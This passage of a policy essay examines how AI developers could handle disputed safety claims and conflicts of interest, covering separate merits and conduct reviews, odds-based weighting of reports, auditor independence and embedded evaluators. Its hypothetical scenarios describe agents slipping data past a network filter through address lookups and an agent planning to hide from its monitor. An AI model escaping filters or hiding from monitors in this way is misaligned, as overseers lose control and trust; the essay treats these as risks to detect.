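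Stelling and her colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing, and it wasn't clear who held a veto. Some developers have since revised their frameworks, but a word like "acceptable" still lets both sides of a dispute claim that the threshold supports them.

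When somebody objects to a project, an intake officer removes the names and rewrites the objection as a claim that engineers can test. In a small team the reviewers may guess who complained, but they don't start with a file about that person. *Blind Expertise* (2010), by the law professor Christopher Robertson, proposed something similar for expert witnesses. An intermediary would choose the expert, who would write an opinion without knowing which side had asked for it.

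The reviewers who judge the safety claim own no shares in the developer or its competitors and don't report to anyone in the dispute. They run the tests and decide whether the results cross the threshold. They have no say in whether the person who complained keeps her job.

Other people review conduct. They find out whether anyone lied, leaked secrets, hid a financial interest or punished a colleague for objecting, and they investigate the manager as well as the person who complained. They can do most of this without knowing whether the model is dangerous. If the company wants to dismiss the person who complained, they can ask, as California courts do, whether it would have dismissed her even if she had not complained.

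The two groups work apart because what one learns could bias the other. An engineer who has just read fifty angry messages from the person who made the safety claim may test it less patiently. An investigator who knows that this person was right about the danger may forgive her for lying to a colleague.

Two temporary rules apply until the reviews finish. First, the developer holds the risky step, such as the start of a training run, for a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, while staff continue all other work. Second, the hold then ends unless the merits reviewers extend it because of their test results. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted 11 days and two weeks, so a large developer can evidently withstand a hold of that length.

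The company also needs approval from an outside party, such as an arbitrator, before it dismisses the person who objected. German law protects elected staff representatives in a similar way. An employer can dismiss a works council member for serious misconduct only if the council consents or a labour court overrides its refusal. An AI developer could still cut off a suspected leaker's access to its systems the same day, provided it kept paying her.

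### A training run and a grudge

Suppose a developer is about to train a model on tasks that require internet access. A filter limits which sites its agents can reach. Under the developer's written rule, the run cannot start if an agent gets past the filter in any of 500 test sessions.

A researcher says agents can get messages past the filter by hiding them in the routine lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. Her manager gave her team to somebody else in the spring, and he says she is making trouble because of that. She is also applying for a job at a rival, and he will earn a large bonus if the run finishes by December.

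The intake officer sends two outside engineers a single sentence: "Agents in this environment can send data out through address lookups." The engineers get a copy of the environment and spend nine days on the 500 sessions while the run is on hold. An employment lawyer who has never met the engineers reads the messages between the researcher and her manager.

| | Her motive was clean | She stood to gain |
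|---|---|---|
| **The filter leaks** | The run waits for a repair. She goes back to work. | The run waits for the same repair. She faces discipline only for actual misconduct, such as forging a message. |
| **The filter holds** | The run starts. She goes back to work, having made an honest mistake. | The run starts. She faces discipline only if she knew the claim was false or broke some other rule. |

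Her motive doesn't affect what happens to the run. Without separate reviews, the top right case is the most dangerous, because the manager can prove the grudge and everyone may forget about the filter. The bottom left case can also go wrong if her colleagues admire her so much that they delay a safe run.

The same applies to the manager. His bonus doesn't show that the filter leaks, and if the engineers find no leak, the run can start even though he will profit from it. If he tried to dismiss her to protect the bonus, the lawyer can report that regardless of what the engineers found.

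"The filter holds" means only that the run passed the test. Even after 500 sessions without an escape, the true escape rate could be as high as about 0.6%, and the developer should have decided before the test whether that was low enough.

### When nobody can check the claim

Some claims can't be tested. Suppose the researcher also says she saw a log in which an agent planned to hide from the monitor, but somebody has since deleted it. The merits reviewers then have only her word, so her motive becomes relevant. They can ask the conduct reviewers one narrow question: how likely would someone in her position be to report this if it weren't true?

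The answer determines how much the report should change their minds. Suppose 100 of 2,000 training runs (5%) are dangerous. A researcher with nothing to gain reports 80% of the dangerous runs and mistakenly reports 5% of the safe ones. She makes 80 true reports and 95 false ones, so a run she reports has about a 46% chance (80/175) of being dangerous.

A researcher who gains either way might also report 80% of the dangerous runs, but 40% of the safe ones. She makes the same 80 true reports and 760 false ones, so the chance that a run she reports is dangerous is 80/840, or about 10%.

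Statisticians usually do this with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The disinterested researcher is 16 times as likely to report a dangerous run as a safe one (80/5), so her report changes the odds to 16 to 19, or a 46% chance. The interested researcher is only twice as likely to (80/40), so the odds become 2 to 19, or about a 10% chance.

Her report still roughly doubles the chance of danger, so ignoring it would be wrong. The manager's denial also needs discounting. If he would describe 95% of safe runs and 90% of dangerous runs as safe, his assurance lowers a 46% chance of danger only to about 44%.

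Now suppose the reviewers find a way to test the run after all. The test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones.

| Evidence | Disinterested reporter | Reporter who gains either way |
|---|---|---|
| Report alone | 46% | 10% |
| Report and one alarm | 94% | 65% |
| Report and two independent alarms | 99.6% | 97% |
| Report and one test without an alarm | 8% | 1% |

Because the test is imperfect, her motive still matters a good deal after one alarm, though it hardly matters after a second. Reviewers who can run another test should therefore do so before they spend a week reading her messages.

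Nobody can measure figures like 16 and 2 precisely, and a manager who wants to start the run will argue for 2. The conduct reviewers could give a range and explain what would change it. They should also weigh supporting witnesses carefully, because three colleagues who heard about the log from her add almost nothing, while someone who read it himself and owns shares in the company adds a lot.

### Disclosure and recusal

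The easiest remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in several jars, which these estimators could see only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers examined the jars more closely and advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high. Some of the estimators advised by the second group knew how their advisers were paid.

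Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The people they advised discounted the disclosed advice, but by too little, and their own estimates averaged about $1 higher than when the interest was secret. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the people they advised worse off.

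The researchers suggest two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate to offset the discount he expects the listener to apply to his advice, and he may also feel free to exaggerate because he has warned the listener. An experiment with coins in a jar differs greatly from an AI safety committee, whose members have reputations to protect and meet repeatedly. But an executive who declares his shares and then argues for a launch may affect his colleagues in much the same way.

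Disclosure can work better if it comes early enough for people to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often avoided them when they could. A committee member who knows the public will see her shareholding may sell it before she joins.

If she keeps the shares, she can recuse herself, which works best when the conflict is narrow. Hindustan Times reported that METR has since hired Ryan Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of leaking. METR also assesses OpenAI's models. Greenblatt shouldn't take part in any review of the leak or the three dismissals, but he could still test another company's monitors for METR. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Recusal is harder for a chief executive with a large shareholding, because he would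 have to recuse himself from nearly every important decision about whether to halt a project.

### Ethics boards

Some companies have asked a standing board of outsiders to review risky projects. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, had an AI ethics board of this kind. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools anyway. Nine members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

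The board's vote didn't stop the drones, but the resignations probably helped stop them. Members can resign only once, and a company can replace them with people who complain less. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power because it can block a release without anyone resigning.

Choosing the members can cause a dispute of its own. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics. Thousands of employees protested against one member's political views, and Google dissolved the council about a week after the announcement, before it had reviewed anything. A merits review should be easier to staff because its members only have to test a specific claim, so their opinions on other subjects matter less.

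### Auditors and who pays them

Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Most proposals for auditing AI developers start from the same arrangement.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy on factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported an implausible number of readings just under the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other people repeat some of the measurements, and later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

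The experiment showed that the same kind of auditor can become much more honest under different rules. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let somebody else choose the auditor. However, it is harder to repeat a measurement of a model's tendency to deceive people than it is for inspectors to repeat a pollution reading.

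In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for "alternative payment models" of this sort. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and developers to accept standard terms, to stop developers shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who move between an auditor and a developer would have a cooling-off period. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions.

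These proposals would create work for some of the people who made them. Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all assess AI developers. That is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their word, such as the Gujarat experiment.

The paper also describes four levels of assurance. Current practice at its best reaches only the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody has the methods to do this yet. The reliability of a clean audit in 2026 therefore still depends partly on the company's honesty.

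METR avoids part of the payment problem. It states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models and computing credits to use them. Donors pay its other costs, and by August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, and if some of that money went to evaluators, their budgets would grow with Anthropic's share price. Unlike a tax inspector, METR also depends on companies to let it in voluntarily. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for taking part and for allowing it more editorial independence than in earlier work.

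### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator could start reviewing the safety claim on its merits within hours, because she already has a desk, a laptop and the passwords. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. It also wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

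UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, although a bank can't remove its inspectors.

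OpenAI's terms are stricter. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring system for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and their laptops never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they couldn't independently disclose what it removed.

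On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
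|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Close to that of risk staff, except for some areas such as model architectures | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models and selected tests and documents |
| What the developer can keep out of the public report | Customer data, privileged material, some architecture details | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
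| Evaluator may explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff and chooses which employees they may talk to. The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni said OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise of employee-like access. These critics all have an interest in embarrassing OpenAI, since it fired the three researchers and the magazine's parent organisation is suing it.

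But Transluce has no such interest, and it published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee, and that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff. A review can therefore judge this point without considering the critics' motives.

Transluce negotiated some useful protections. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and a workspace. It will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It can take a disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. A finding about an unreleased model would therefore reach people with power over the model's release, even though Transluce couldn't tell the public.

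Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might still sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. According to the newsletter, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. If an employee complained that managers had skipped a required review, none of the assessors would be responsible for investigating.

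Redactions can weaken even a report by people with good access. On 5 November METR published a study, separate from the embedding agreement, of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's estimate that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up.

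Both reasons may be true, but the commercial one is a secondary interest, and outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular cut. An evaluator who has seen the full text can help. In 2025, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the redactions were "justified on balance" and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone.

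### Audit laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and her colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators, but SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit.

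Illinois House Bill 3506, introduced in 2025, would set a stricter rule. A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to report on whether it had followed its own safety protocol. The developer would choose the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat chose theirs. It would also write the protocol, and an audit against a vague protocol would be easy to pass.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but has less force. Six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and promised to use independent external auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported at the signing that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable.

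Still, the accord seems to have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the four assessments. The company was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit, so it might have announced them anyway. The assessments may well satisfy the accord, but Altman had promised more than that two weeks before he signed it.

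None of these measures provides for a hold while reviewers test a disputed claim, or for outside approval before a developer dismisses an objector. A developer could add both to its own safety framework. In California, it would then risk a fine for ignoring them.

### Delay, secrecy, bad faith and a shortage of experts

Developers will object that a hold costs money and gives competitors time to catch up. Suppose a two-week delay costs $100 million and the review would catch any real danger. A claim with a 10% chance of being true then justifies a hold if the harm would exceed $1 billion (0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million). If the chance is 46%, the harm would have to exceed only about $220 million. Because a complainant's motive can change how likely the claim seems, it can reasonably affect whether the developer holds the run while waiting for evidence. Once the test results are in, the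 developer should base its decision on them.

The calculation is also a reason to limit holds to serious harms. If any complaint about a rude chatbot could stop a training run, managers would soon find ways around the procedure.

Secrecy is harder to handle when the claim concerns something evaluators aren't allowed to see, such as a model's architecture. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. One engineer could read the design and tell the others whether the claim was right. The developer could then publish the threshold, the result and a list of what the reviewers had not been allowed to see. The list matters because a finding of no danger is much weaker if the reviewers couldn't examine the part of the system where danger was most likely.

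Some people will complain in bad faith. A researcher who is about to lose her job for poor work might raise a safety concern to gain protection, and a rival could encourage an employee to delay a launch. The developer can require anyone who asks for a hold to propose a test that could prove the concern wrong, or to explain why no test is possible. It can also refuse another hold on the same claim without new evidence. An arbitrator can approve a dismissal quickly if the poor reviews predate the complaint. These rules won't stop every false complaint, but they would limit each one to at most one short delay.

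Punishing complainants whose claims fail would deter more false reports, but it would also silence honest people. The disinterested researcher in the earlier calculation was wrong more often than right, with 95 false reports and 80 true ones, yet a developer would still want to hear from her.

The last objection is that few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and most of those have worked for a developer, own shares in one or have friends there. Strict cooling-off periods would exclude many of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors without enough expertise use subcontractors or form consortia. People with ties could explain the system and suggest tests, while people without ties would choose among the tests and vote on the result. A retired engineer who sold her last shares five years ago can count how many of 500 agents got past a filter even if she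 doesn't know how this year's models work.
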